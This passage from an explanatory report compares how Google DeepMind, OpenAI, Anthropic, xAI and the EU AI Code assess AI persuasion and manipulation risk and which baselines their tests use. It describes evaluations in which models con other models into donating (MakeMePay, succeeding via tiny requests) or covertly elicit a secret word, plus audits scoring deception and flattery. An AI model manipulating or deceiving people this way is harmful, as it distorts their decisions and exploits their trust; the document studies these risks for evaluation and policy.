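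The outside testing for manipulation also had no human participants. Testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This measured the model's propensity to produce such responses, not how effective they would be at manipulating people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro.

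### When a competitor's model counts

The framework adds a second baseline once a model has reached a critical level for misuse. Google DeepMind then decides whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough for a public release, and it may consider what other public models can do. The company reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It may also consider how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones.

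The company compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it is dangerous, and with today's world to decide whether releasing it would make things worse. One advantage over using competitors' models from the start is that the company has to record that the model reached the critical level even if it goes ahead with the release, so banks and governments would have reason to prepare. For critical levels, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

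Williams and colleagues' objections to excusing a release by pointing to existing harm also apply to this clause, especially when a chatbot harms its own users. The framework also allows weaker protection against model theft if comparable public models have weaker protection.

### OpenAI's comparisons with people

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. It defined the levels of persuasion risk by comparison with people. "Medium" meant that a model's output was about as effective at changing beliefs as typical human-written material. "High" meant that it was more effective, and "critical" meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

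The company used this scale in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional human writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of the 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model just above the threshold for medium risk. This was a cautious reading of the data. If "better" means only a higher average, an AI exactly as persuasive as the human writers would have done better in about six of the 12.

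OpenAI also tested how GPT-4o's voice affected the political party preferences of more than 3,800 Americans. AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. Both AI effects had almost disappeared a week later. This is a rare example of a developer comparing AI conversations with human ones, but the result is out of date. It also can't be compared directly with the later experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, because those used text.

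### Simulated targets

From late 2024, OpenAI relied more on tests in which the target was another AI model. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a second model, which has been told it has $100 to spend. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get a second model to say a secret word without the second model realising that this is the goal.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games, more than the company's earlier models in both cases. In MakeMePay, it often succeeded by asking for only $2 or $3 of the $100.

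Asking for a very small sum is a trick that needs only one prepared sentence. A script that sent "Could you spare $2?" to the simulated target might have done nearly as well, in which case the 57% would mostly measure how generous the target is. Including such a bot would be easy, because a simulated target needs no recruitment or payment and can't be harmed. Even with that baseline, the test would show only how easily one AI model persuades another.

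A third test, ChangeMyView, did have a human baseline. It used posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters compared the persuasiveness of the AI's replies with that of forum members' replies. Several OpenAI models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning a randomly chosen AI reply had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. The test measured how persuasive the replies seemed to the raters, but not whether they changed the raters' own minds.

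### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from its *Preparedness Framework*. The company said persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for tracked risks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

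OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses as its baseline what people could do with the tools available in about 2021, without frontier AI. A harm counts only if it is new compared with that baseline, but it can qualify because its scale, its cost or the kind of person able to cause it is new. Propaganda and romance fraud are much older than 2021, but a lone fraudster who could use frontier AI to befriend thousands of people would meet the definition, so the criterion doesn't clearly exclude persuasion.

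OpenAI has a better argument about speed. Mass persuasion usually takes time, which gives a company some chance to notice it and respond, whereas an engineered virus can't be recalled. Google DeepMind similarly recommends fairly modest protection against theft for models with dangerous manipulative abilities, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The argument is less convincing for an individual victim, who may never recover their savings.

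Critics of OpenAI's decision to downgrade deception included the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who told *Fortune* in April 2025 that it was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Later evidence from debates supports his point about the trend. Misuse investigations show what people actually do with a model, which laboratory tests can't, but they begin only after release and cover only the company's own services.

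### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic compared its models with paid human writers in 2024 but didn't use the result to set a danger level. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments.

Anthropic's later system cards cover related behaviour. For the *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), an AI auditor put the model through many simulated conversations, and a judge scored it for traits such as deception and flattery. These tests also measure propensity, and Anthropic compared the scores with those of its earlier models.

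xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups harmful manipulation with weapons and cybersecurity as a "dual-use" capability, meaning one that people can use for good or harm. xAI and Google DeepMind therefore both include manipulation in their assessments of dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did until 2025.

### What the EU requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A sample safety framework from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) has the same four categories.

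The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers who sign the Code must evaluate their models, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits they set in advance. They then report to the European Commission's AI Office.

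OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. By signing, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to assess harmful manipulation for the EU, a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

The Code doesn't require a particular baseline for manipulation. It refers to models that "significantly enhance" people's ability to persuade or deceive, which implies a comparison but doesn't specify with what. Its list of possible methods includes human uplift studies, which normally have a comparison group, but also benchmarks, simulations and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour. A developer could therefore submit a test with simulated targets and no human participants. However, the Code also requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and the AI Office could object to such a test on those grounds.

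The Code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that has already gone through the full process. This saves work when a developer releases a minor variant, but it makes the earlier model the baseline, so many small increases in risk can add up.

A separate part of the AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and its wording includes a baseline. The ban applies when a manipulative or deceptive technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken". This compares the person's decision with the one they would have made without any contact with the AI, so an accused company couldn't easily defend itself by showing that a human salesperson would have misled the customer just as well.

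Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for baselines, because the Commission could add the comparison groups that a developer left out.

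### Official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments. It describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. The first conclusion relies on human baselines, which many experiments lack.

The UK's AI Security Institute has helped fill that gap by funding the experiments with debaters and canvassers. Developers could use the same design in their own safety tests, though it would cost far more than using flashcards as the baseline.

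### Which comparisons developers have published

The table covers tests of how well a model persuades, so it leaves out tests of propensity. Where a model and a person both wrote fixed text, the person's text counts as a human baseline.

| Test | No contact | Static text | Trivial bot | Human | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro safety test (2025) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
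| Google DeepMind, study of 10,101 people (2026) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o text (2024) | Not reported | Yes, for the chatbots | No | Yes, for the articles | Not reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o voice (2024) | Not reported | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView (2024–25) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay (2024–25) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
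| Anthropic, written arguments (2024) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
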